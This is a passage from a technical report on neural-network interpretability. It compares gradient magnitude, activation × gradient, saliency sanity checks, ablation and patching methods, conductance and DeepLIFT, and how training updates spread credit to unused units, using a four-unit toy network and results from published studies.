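*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* left saliency maps out of its experiments because they use absolute values, which hide negative evidence, meaning features that lower the output being explained. Its results suggest that such evidence is real, since covering pixels with negative scores raised the target output. But on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods compared were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

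The argument for saliency is that it measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and the same paper gives an example in which each is useful. Suppose a model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the rates and choose the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The paper calls the rates local attributions and the amounts global ones. It suggests using local attributions to find small input changes that would fool a network, and describes global ones as better for explaining an output.

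This defence works, but it limits what gradient magnitude can show. A high score identifies a good place to intervene, but it's weak evidence that the decision depended on the unit's actual activation. For unit 3, it would be misleading.

### Measuring the capacity to learn

Sensitivity is more useful when researchers care about how well a network can keep learning. Liu and colleagues, for example, look for reinforcement-learning neurons that can no longer adapt, and reset them so that the agent can keep learning. An existing method, ReDo, resets neurons with small average activations. Their gradient-based measure, GraMa, averages the magnitude of the loss gradient at each neuron over a batch of data and divides it by the average for the neuron's layer. The reset gives neurons below a threshold new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero.

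The main tests used BRO-net, an agent whose network has normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's values, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it. Liu and colleagues argue that both features make the size of a neuron's activation a poor guide to whether the neuron can still learn. The agents controlled simulated humanoid and dog bodies, and the program checked for neurons to reset every 1,000 steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of performance over three runs, relative to an agent without resets, which scores 1.

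| Task | Resets guided by gradients | Resets guided by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 1.21 ± 0.03 | 1.17 ± 0.07 |
| Humanoid run | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| Dog stand | 1.12 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.12 |
| Dog walk | 1.08 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |

Resetting by gradient did better than resetting by activation on all four tasks, although the difference on the first task is small and there were only three runs. On three of the tasks, resetting by activation was worse than not resetting at all. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason on the dog-walking task, where ReDo reset many neurons that had low activity but still had large gradients, and so still had the potential to learn.

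Whether the gradient is taken before or after the nonlinearity matters here too. Liu and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron that is off for all the data also scores zero on GraMa. Their formula takes the gradient at the activation, which would give unit 3 in the running example the highest score of the four, even though it is off. But the proof relies on the ReLU's slope being zero, so it holds for the gradient at the pre-activation. With that gradient, the four units score 0.47, 2.35, 0 and 1.18 on the example input. Unit 1, the most active, has the lowest score of the three that are on.

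The gradient at a neuron is an incomplete measure even of its capacity to learn. A freshly reset neuron has outgoing weights of zero, so a change in its activation can't affect the output. Its gradient is therefore zero, and GraMa gives it the lowest possible score. It can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the neuron's activation. If unit 3 were reset to incoming weights of (1, 1) and an output weight of 0, it would have an activation of 3, and one step with α = 0.1 would raise its output weight to 0.3.

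In one test, removing the neurons that GraMa flagged for low gradients during training on the dog-walking task reduced the agent's performance only slightly, and by less than removing those that the activation measure flagged. This supports treating a neuron with consistently tiny gradients as dispensable, but it doesn't show that the agent currently relies on neurons with large gradients.

### Gradients in sparse autoencoders

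A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned features. One common version, TopK, keeps the k most active features on each input and sets the rest to zero. It therefore has little reason to learn a feature that is usually weak but strongly affects the model's output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tried to correct this by choosing the k features with the highest values of

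z + β × z × |g|

where z is the feature's value before the selection, g is the gradient of the model's loss along the feature's direction, and β sets how much the gradient counts. A feature at zero gains nothing from a steep gradient, so this rule avoids the problem with unit 3. It also means that the method uses activation times gradient magnitude, and its results aren't a test of magnitude alone.

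Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000. The gradients for the features they sampled had an average magnitude of roughly 0.00002 to 0.00003, so even with such a large β, the gradient term counted for only about two to three times as much as the activation term. Raising β too far made the reconstructions worse.

They had good reason to expect gradients to help. When they randomly perturbed GPT-2's activations, the size of a perturbation was only weakly related to its effect on the loss, and the effect could vary a thousandfold with the perturbation's direction. A gradient-based estimate predicted the effect better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

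In the main experiments, on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoder left less of its capacity unused. With 32 features active at a time, 34 percent of its features were dead (silent for five batches in a row), compared with 43 percent for TopK. When Olmo and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations in arbitrary contexts, the tokens associated with the feature gained, on average, over five times as much probability as with TopK features. Three human raters found the two sets of features about equally interpretable.

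The average effect rose fivefold because fewer features had no effect at all; the strongest features in the two autoencoders had similar effects. Steering tests what a feature can do when someone turns it up, often in a text where the model wasn't using it. Olmo and colleagues also warn that a model may ignore small changes around its actual activations and respond only to larger ones. Gradients would then miss features that matter.

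### Randomisation tests

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. An edge detector also outlines a bird in a photograph, without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) therefore proposed two tests that any explanation of a trained network should pass.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compares its maps with those of a network that learned the true labels. If the maps barely change, they can't explain what the network learned. The experiments used Inception V3 on photographs and smaller networks on images of digits and clothing.

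- **Passed:** plain gradients, and GradCAM, which weights the activations in the last convolutional layer by their average gradients.
- **Failed:** guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back, and guided GradCAM, which multiplies its maps by GradCAM's.
- **Mixed:** gradient × input and integrated gradients.

In the mixed cases, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The input was the same in both maps, and its pattern dominated the product.

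Activation × gradient carries the same risk. If each output weight in the four-unit network were randomly set to +1 or −1, the absolute scores would always be 3, 0.5, 0 and 2, equal to the activations. Only the signs would reflect the new weights, which is another reason to keep the sign of an update score.

Gradient magnitude passes the test easily. In the four-unit network, the magnitudes are the sizes of the output weights, so they must change when those weights do. Unit 3's score of 5 passes the test but gives no information about what produced the score of 0.1.

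Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the failures may come from the choice of images. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network and a trained one might both highlight it, and the similarity would be weak evidence about the method. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the trained network's maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps highlighted both.

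Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the tests are too weak to rank methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps for the reader to compare by eye, which is the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues warned about. They also didn't repeat the test with shuffled labels. But *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) gives some support to their point about tasks, because every method it compared passed a full weight randomisation test on a synthetic dataset.

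Researchers still use these tests, sometimes to claim more than the tests can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its image model layer by layer, found that the maps changed considerably, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Gu, Wang and colleagues are more cautious in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). They describe gradient and activation saliency as computationally efficient but not a direct measure of causal influence, and they judge explanations by masking parts of the image and rerunning the model.

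## Scoring units by removing or replacing them

The most direct way to find out whether a decision depended on a unit is to change the unit's activation and run the network again. On this counterfactual view, a decision depends on a unit if a different activation of that unit would have changed the decision.

In the four-unit network, setting unit 1 to zero lowers the score from 0.1 to −0.5 and the probability of "yes" from 0.525 to about 0.38, so "no" becomes the more likely choice. Removing unit 2 has nearly the same effect. Removing unit 4 makes "yes" more likely, and removing unit 3, which was off, changes nothing.

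The main advantage of removing or replacing a unit is that it measures an actual change in the output instead of extrapolating from a slope. Li and Janson point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that gradients are local, so they can misrepresent a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear network. But testing every unit takes one run per unit, and the researcher has to choose a replacement value.

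When a decision has a wide margin, there may be no single unit whose removal reverses it. Researchers therefore usually measure how much the score or the loss changes, whether or not the decision flips.

### Choosing a replacement

Let s be the original score and s(r) the score after replacing a unit's activation with r. The effect of the replacement is s − s(r). A positive effect means that the unit's actual activation supported the decision more than r would have. The common methods differ in how they choose r:

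- **Zero ablation** uses 0.
- **Mean ablation** uses the unit's average activation over a dataset.
- **Resample ablation** uses the unit's activation on another input, drawn at random.
- **Activation patching** uses the unit's activation on an input that the researcher chose for comparison. For a sentence about Mary giving John an apple, the comparison might be the same sentence with different names.

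Suppose the dataset for the four-unit network consists of the inputs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which have scores of 0.1, 1.1 and 4.2. The table gives the effect of replacing each unit's activation on the input (1, 2).

| Unit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching from (2, 1) | Patching from (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | −5 |
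| 4 | −1.0 | −0.17 | −0.5 | 0 |

Unit 2 supports "yes" compared with zero, opposes it compared with its activation on (2, 1), and makes no difference compared with its average. Unit 3 has no effect under zero ablation, but on (−1, 2) it has an activation of 1, which adds 5 to the score. Compared with that input, unit 3 being off is the main reason the score was so low. These results are all correct, because each measures a unit's effect against a different baseline.

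### Removal and the update score

The zero-ablation column is identical to the activation × gradient scores because the output is the sum of each activation times its output weight. That weight is the unit's gradient, so removing a unit subtracts its activation × gradient score from the output. Removing several units subtracts the sum of their scores.

Removal effects and activation × gradient scores no longer match once a later layer is nonlinear. Suppose the network passes its score through one more ReLU, so the output is max(0, s). At s = 0.1 this ReLU is on and has a slope of 1, so every activation × gradient score stays the same. But removing unit 1 now lowers the output only from 0.1 to 0, an effect of 0.1 instead of 0.6. Unit 2's effect also falls to 0.1, from 0.5. Unit 4's effect is still −1.0, because removing it keeps the final ReLU on.

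With smooth functions, the error comes from the gradient changing as the activation moves towards zero. If g is the gradient at the actual activation h, and g′ is the rate at which the gradient changes with h, then

s − s(0) = h × g − ½ × h² × g′ + higher-order terms

Activation × gradient is a first-order approximation to the effect of setting a unit's activation to zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the corresponding product for a network's inputs in the same way.

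Removing a unit moves its multiplier m from 1 to 0, so the effect of removal is the slope ∂s/∂m averaged over that range. The update score uses only the slope at m = 1. The multiplier version of the update score is therefore a first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation, and it is exact when the slope is constant. Mozer and Smolensky's pruning method relied on the same approximation.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) uses this estimate to decide which neurons to reset in a language model after excessive supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. It scores each neuron by its effect on a target token's logit, at the positions where fine-tuning most sharpened the model's predictions. For neurons that add directly to the residual stream (the running total that later layers take as input), the score is the amount they add directly to the logit. For the others, including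 those that compute attention queries and keys, it is activation × gradient. The paper treats the scores as a ranking of neurons, not a full causal explanation, partly because later components can cancel what earlier ones added.

This score implicitly compares each activation with zero. To focus on what fine-tuning changed, one could instead subtract the original model's activation at the same position and multiply the difference by the gradient.

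### Gradient estimates with another reference

A researcher can include any reference activation r in the update score by applying the multiplier m to the difference between the unit's activation h and r. The unit then outputs r + m × (h − r), and at m = 1 the network's score rises with m at the rate (h − r) × g, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to h. Setting r = 0 gives the original multiplier score, h × g.

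Attribution patching takes r from a comparison input x′ and estimates the effect of patching as

s − s(r) ≈ (h(x) − h(x′)) × g(x)

The estimate takes a forward pass on each input and one backward pass on x, however many units there are. Li and Janson describe a version that estimates the effect of ablating each connection between components and keeps the connections with the largest estimates. Estimates of this kind match both patching columns exactly in the four-unit network, but their accuracy in language models has to be tested by experiment. For unit 3, multiplying the difference of −1 by the gradient of 5 gives −5. That large gradient was a misleading measure of what the unit contributed, but it is the correct factor for estimating the effect of patching.

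A gradient at one point can still poorly predict the effect of a large change. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 10.01, its output is only 0.01, but gradient × input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias. At an input just below 10, both scores are zero.

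Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids the jump by using average slopes. It runs the network on a reference input to get a reference pre-activation z₀ for each unit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that the basic version, called the Rescale rule, is equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient. Where ordinary backpropagation uses the slope φ′(z) of a nonlinear function, DeepLIFT uses

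(φ(z) − φ(z₀))/(z − z₀)

A unit's contribution is the resulting slope multiplied by h − h₀, the difference between the unit's activation and its reference activation. The contributions in a layer add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs. In the example with the bias of −10 and a reference of zero, the average slope is 0.01/10.01, so the input's contribution is 0.01.

DeepLIFT can find contributions that removing one unit at a time would miss. Suppose the output is the smaller of i₁ + i₂ and 1, and both inputs are 1. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero, but removing both inputs lowers the output to 0. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution of 0.5.

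If the output is the smaller of two positive inputs, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can give the smaller input all the credit, although the output depends on both. DeepLIFT therefore has a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately.

Integrated gradients, the path-averaging method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The score for input i is

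IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up to s(x) − s(x′). In practice, software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at many points, typically 20 to 300 according to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021).

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to hidden units with a measure called conductance. It adds up the part of every input's integrated gradient that passes through the unit:

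Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dt

Their software was slow, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to simplify the formula to

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂h) × (dh/dt) dt

To compute a unit's conductance, one moves from the reference input to the actual input in small steps, multiplies each change in the unit's activation by the unit's gradient at that step, and adds up the products. If a unit's activation rises from 0 to 2 but the output stops responding above 1, its conductance is 1, while activation × gradient at the end of the path is zero.

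Averaging along a path doesn't necessarily bring a score closer to the effect of removing a single unit. In the four-unit network with the extra ReLU, with (0, 0) as the reference input, all the activations grow together along the path, so the final ReLU stays on with a slope of 1. Unit 1's conductance is therefore 0.6, the same as its activation × gradient, although removing it alone lowers the output by only 0.1. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* notes that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero likewise equals gradient × input in any ReLU network without biases.

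### Comparing the estimates with removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with zero ablation in an image classifier. Their units were filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a method ranked highest and switched them off one at a time. They then correlated the method's scores with the drops in the predicted label's score.

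| Method | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence (average gradient along the path) | 0.487 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues caution that removing one filter at a time is much like calculating a gradient with a large step, so the test favours activation × gradient. This is a good reason not to conclude that conductance is worse, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the first-order estimate closely tracked single removals in this network.

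Conductance scores were better than activation × gradient for choosing filters for new classifiers. With five filters chosen by conductance, the classifiers averaged 68.9 percent accuracy over four sets of labels, against 56.9 percent with five chosen by activation × gradient. With 20 filters, the averages were 87.8 and 84.4 percent. This test measures whether filters help to recognise a class across many images, not what one decision depended on.

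Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested groups of neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they took the 10 percent of neurons whose activations differed most from their activations on an all-black image, and replaced those activations with the ones from the all-black image. They compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer |
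|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance took 564 seconds to calculate and was no more accurate than a single gradient, which took 14. DeepLIFT was clearly better in the second layer and took 15 seconds. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against using the single gradient in most cases, because it can fail badly when the output has stopped responding to a unit.

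### How much the replacement value matters

Li and Janson separate two reasons why replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance. The replacement removes information about the input, which they call deletion. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that makes no sense. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model depended on the original activation.

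To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the unit fixed at a, normal output)

Here the loss L measures how much the two outputs differ, and the average is over the inputs for a task. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant.

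Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, using prompts whose correct completion is the name of the person who receives an object. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0 percent of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7 percent of the loss from resample ablation. They attribute the older methods' extra loss to spoofing. If they are right, most of the loss that those methods measured in this test came from the replacement values, not from removing the original activations.

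The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking they got by patching in activations from the same prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation is poorly suited to explaining a single decision because it needs a range of inputs. With only one input, the least damaging constant is the unit's actual activation, so every unit would score zero. The method measures how much a task depends on a unit's activation varying from one input to another.

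In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama propose a simpler replacement, the neuron's most common activation. Their method, peak ablation, sorts a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reason that a neuron stays at a default activation unless it detects something relevant, so resetting it to that default should remove information while adding little noise.

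The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct after half of the attention neurons were replaced in three language models and an image model called ViT. The neurons were chosen at random, and each percentage is an average over three selections. In the last column, the replacement activations come from random characters or, for ViT, random pixels.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
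|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 18.6 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but its lead over mean ablation was only one or two points, and it had no advantage in ViT. With 90 percent of RoBERTa's neurons replaced, peak ablation did more damage than zero ablation, leaving accuracy at 6.4 percent instead of 11.2 percent. Resampling did much more damage than any of the three constants, lowering accuracy in Mistral by 33 points, compared with 9 for peak ablation. Because the neurons were chosen at random, the study measures how much damage each kind of replacement does, but not which neurons matter most.

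### Activations that never occur together

The main objection to the counterfactual view is that a replacement can put a network into a state it would never reach in normal operation. In the four-unit network, unit 2 is on only when the first input is positive, and unit 3 is on only when it is negative. Patching unit 3's activation from (−1, 2) into the run on (1, 2) turns both on, which no input could do, and raises the score to 5.1. In a deep network, the decision might change simply because later layers received a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

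Drawing the replacement from real data doesn't solve the problem, since unit 3's activation of 1 occurs on a real input. Pochinkov and colleagues found that some neurons' activations cluster around two separate values, so even a single neuron's mean can be a value it rarely takes.

One remedy is to use comparison inputs that differ from the original only in the relevant respect, so that the replacement fits better with the activations left in place. Li and Janson consider this the best earlier approach when suitable pairs exist, but such pairs are hard or impossible to construct for many tasks. The replacement also depends on the original input, so it may retain some of the information the researcher meant to remove. Optimal ablation avoids the need for pairs and reduces spoofing but can't rule it out, because any value may convey something to later layers.

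Another option is to replace related units together. Patching all four units from (−1, 2) gives a score of 4.2, which is what the network normally produces on that input, but the result no longer shows the effect of any one unit.

The unusual state isn't a problem for some purposes. An engineer who plans to delete a neuron needs to know how the network behaves without it, however strange the resulting activations are. The objection matters more when a researcher uses the same experiment to explain a decision the intact network made. Later units may also compensate for the missing one, which would make it look less important than it was.

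An update score depends on the network's behaviour close to its actual state, while ablation can move the network far from that state. If the two disagree, the gradient may have missed a real dependence, or the ablation may have caused a malfunction unrelated to the original decision.

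## Does an update strengthen the units the decision used?

A unit with a positive activation × gradient score was by definition raising the output, at least for small changes. But an update can also raise the activation of a unit that had no effect on the decision.

### How credit spreads to unused units

A weight in an early layer usually affects many units, so changing it to strengthen a useful unit also changes the others.

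Let θ be the list of weights that determine the activations in some layer, and suppose that θ affects the score only through that layer. Unit i has activation hᵢ and signed gradient gᵢ. By the chain rule, a step with learning rate α and reward r changes the weights by

Δθ = α × r × Σⱼ gⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂θ

(As before, this uses the gradient of the score in place of the gradient of the log-probability.) For a small step, each activation then changes by

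Δhᵢ ≈ (∂hᵢ/∂θ) · Δθ = α × r × Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ × gⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ = (∂hᵢ/∂θ) · (∂hⱼ/∂θ). In matrix form, Δh ≈ α × r × K × g.

The matrix K records how far each pair of units depends on the same weights. If no two units share any weights, the off-diagonal entries are zero and each activation moves in the direction of its own gradient. Otherwise, one unit's gradient also affects how other units' activations move.

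A small network shows this. An input of 1 passes through a weight of 1 to a shared value, which feeds two units through weights of 1. The output is the first unit's activation, and the second unit does not affect it. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient update raises the shared weight and the first unit's incoming weight to 1.1, while the second unit's incoming weight stays at 1.

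| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Signed gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Activation after the step | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 1.1 × 1 = 1.1 |

Here K's diagonal entries are 2 and its other entries are 1, so the formula predicts increases of 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.01 comes from both weights increasing at once.

The unused unit's activation can even grow more than the used unit's. If the unused unit's weight were 3, its activation would rise from 3 to 3.3, and an analyst who ranked units by activation growth would put it first.

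An activation can also rise when the unit lowered the score for the decision. Suppose the second unit does reach the output, with an output weight of −0.25. Its activation × gradient is −0.25, but the step raises its activation from 1 to about 1.048, because the increase in the shared weight outweighs the decrease in its own weight. The step also moves its output weight from −0.25 to −0.15, so the unit now takes about 0.157 off the score instead of 0.25, even though it is more active.

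Multiplying each activation change by the unit's gradient and adding the products gives α × r × gᵀKg, which can't be negative when the reward is positive. In that case, the changes together push the score up or leave it unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that each unit's change does so.

### How updates build up minor units

Even without shared weights, an update can greatly strengthen a unit that barely affected the decision. Suppose unit 3 in the four-unit network had incoming weights of (0.01, 0), so that its activation on the input (1, 2) was 0.01 instead of zero. With its output weight of 5, it would add 0.05 to the score, compared with 0.6 from unit 1.

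After one step with α = 0.1, unit 3 has an activation of 2.51 and adds about 12.55 to the score, while unit 1 adds 1.55. Unit 3, which has the steep gradient, now dominates the decision. A smaller step of 0.001 would keep unit 1 ahead, at 0.609, but would still more than triple unit 3's contribution, to 0.175. Activation × gradient, calculated before the step, correctly gives 0.05 for unit 3 and 0.6 for unit 1.

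Something similar happens on the output side, as one can see from the form of the gradient in a language model. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, studied the model's MLP layers, which hold its ordinary neurons. In each of these layers, one matrix turns the incoming vector into neuron activations, and a second matrix turns the activations back into a vector for later layers. The gradient for either matrix is a sum over the tokens in the prompt:

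∂L/∂W = Σᵢ xᵢᵀδᵢ

L is the loss, xᵢ is the matrix's input at token i, and δᵢ is the gradient arriving from later layers. A prompt of n tokens therefore gives only n pairs of vectors, however large the matrix is. Katz and colleagues translated these vectors into words with the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to a vector from the middle of the network.

In one example, they edited a model to answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". The gradient for the first matrix corresponded to the word "team", reflecting the layer's input. The gradient for the second matrix pointed towards the new answer. In this pattern, which they call "imprint and shift", an update adds copies of the layer's input to the neurons' incoming weights, or subtracts them, and shifts their outgoing weights towards the target.

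At a given token, the update moves every neuron's outgoing weights along the same vector δᵢ, by an amount proportional to the neuron's activation. It therefore also pushes neurons that were active for unrelated reasons towards the target. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and an output weight of 0, its activation × gradient is zero, but a step with α = 0.1 raises the weight to 0.2. The next time the same input comes up, the neuron adds 0.4 to the score.

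Reading a gradient as words can thus show what an update would store, but it is much less informative about which neurons produced the original answer. In the Messi example, the person editing the model supplied the target. The result about rerunning the layer also assumes that the layer's inputs stay the same, so it leaves out the effects of updating earlier layers.

### Saliency for a training step

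Some work on image classifiers starts from the update on purpose. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, looked for the parts of an image that matter for training a network, as opposed to the parts behind its output. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location in the image, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per location. NormGrad scores each location u by the size of its term:

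mᵤ = ‖xᵤ‖ × ‖gᵤ‖

Here xᵤ is the list of activations entering the layer at that location and gᵤ is the gradient at the layer's output. (This is the formula for the simplest kind of convolution, which looks at one location at a time.)

On a picture of a cat and a dog, with "tiger cat" as the target class, the map highlighted both animals. The dog also contributes to the gradient, but in the opposite direction, and the score discards the sign. To separate the two, Rebuffi and colleagues added an inner training step, calculating the map from the loss the network would have after one small update on the image, ℓ(θ − ε∇ℓ(θ, x), x). The new map highlighted the cat, and a version with the inner step reversed highlighted the dog. The evidence consists of a few example images, and the inner step made little difference when an image had no competing object.

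Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) come very close to this report's measure in the follow-up, *There and Back Again*. They imagine inserting a layer that leaves the activations unchanged, and work out how training would change its parameters. Each location contributes activation × gradient to the update if the layer multiplies every activation by 1, and the gradient alone if the layer adds 0. They interpret both kinds of saliency map as measures of how much each location contributes to a training step.

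Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether imaginary parameters are a good substitute for the weights that training changes. They compared NormGrad maps from an inserted convolution with maps from the network's own convolutions on 50,000 images. The average rank correlation was between about 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the layer. They didn't run this check for the multiplier version.

They also tested how often the brightest point of a map fell on the right object. With ResNet50 and the best layer for each method, activation × gradient scored 90.2 percent, NormGrad 84.6 and plain gradients 83.9. With VGG16, an older network, plain gradients scored 86.6 percent and activation × gradient 86.4. Like the earlier object-finding results for saliency maps, these scores don't show what the classifier relied on.

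The follow-up reused the inner step to make any saliency method more sensitive to the class it is explaining. For 1,000 images, Rebuffi and colleagues compared the map for the class the network ranked most likely with the map for the class it ranked least likely. The two maps should have little in common, and the inner step weakened the correlation between them for nearly all the methods.

This is useful for making maps that differ between classes, but it is a drawback when explaining a decision, because after the inner step the activations and gradients belong to a slightly different network from the one that decided. The modified unit 3 from above would look more important as a result, since its contribution more than triples after a step of 0.001.

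### Turning attribution into an update

Layer-wise feedback propagation works in the other direction, first estimating how much each connection contributed and then using those estimates to decide which connections to strengthen. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes step by step. This method runs the network forwards, then passes the output score back through the layers to the input. Each neuron passes all the relevance it receives from the layer above to neurons in the layer below.

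In a ReLU network without biases, the simplest rule for dividing relevance gives the same result as activation × gradient. The two methods can therefore identify the same units as contributing and still change the weights differently.

A training rule of this kind is designed to strengthen whatever contributed to the output. If networks learn well under it, that would show that the rule works, but not what ordinary gradient training strengthens. The rule also wouldn't remove the spillover. In the two-unit example, the shared weight contributed to the output, so any rule that increases it also raises the unused unit's activation.

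### Ablating neurons whose weights changed

The forum post *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes the most direct experiment on real updates. The researchers trained a three-layer language model with 12.2 million parameters on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recorded how each piece of training text changed each weight, except those in the largest matrices, which convert between words and vectors. The record took up about 882 gigabytes.

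They then looked for neurons whose weights had jumped in response to particular words:

1. At each training step, they kept only the largest weight changes, amounting to about 0.13 percent of the model's parameters.
2. For each of these weights, they collected the texts behind the changes and picked out words that were unusually common in them.
3. They grouped the weights by neuron, since the weights with large changes often belonged to the same one.
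4. They set the neuron's weights to zero and checked whether the model's predictions of those words changed.

One neuron in the last layer had large weight changes on texts containing "war". In 232 cases, the model predicted "war" with the neuron intact, with it ablated, or both. Ablating the neuron changed the prediction in 56 percent of these cases. The researchers could identify the neuron from its weight changes but not from activations alone, because its average activation on "war" was neither especially high nor low.

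Other neurons gave weaker results. Ablating a neuron that the method linked to sports changed only 13.8 percent of the predictions involving "season". The method also did far worse in the first layer than in the last. The table gives averages for the neurons the researchers examined in each matrix.

| Location | Words whose predictions changed | Share of those words picked out in advance |
|---|---|---|
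| Last layer, second matrix | 35.1 | 13.7% |
| Last layer, first matrix | 192.3 | 3.5% |
| First layer, second matrix | 260.5 | 2.3% |
| First layer, first matrix | 179.0 | 1.7% |

Ablating one first-layer neuron changed predictions of 330 different words, and the method had picked out eight of them, mostly digits. The researchers linked training texts to 46 neurons, and 23 of those, all in the last layer, showed some connection to specific words. The researchers suggest that early neurons build features for later layers to use, which would make their effects on particular words hard to trace. They also couldn't connect the changes in attention heads to anything the heads did.

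The study ranked weights by the absolute size of their changes, so its ranking doesn't distinguish strengthening from weakening. Texts about war changed the "war" neuron's weights a great deal. But in the post's examples, the intact model predicted a placeholder for unknown words, and ablating the neuron changed the prediction to "war". The neuron was therefore making "war" less likely in those sentences, and it would be a mistake to describe it as a unit that training strengthened to predict "war".

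The post gives no flip rates for randomly chosen neurons, so it's hard to say how unusual 56 percent is. The method also pools updates from five passes through the training data. It can suggest what a neuron came to do, but it doesn't show that a decision used the neuron before an update changed it.

### Changes that show up on unrelated text

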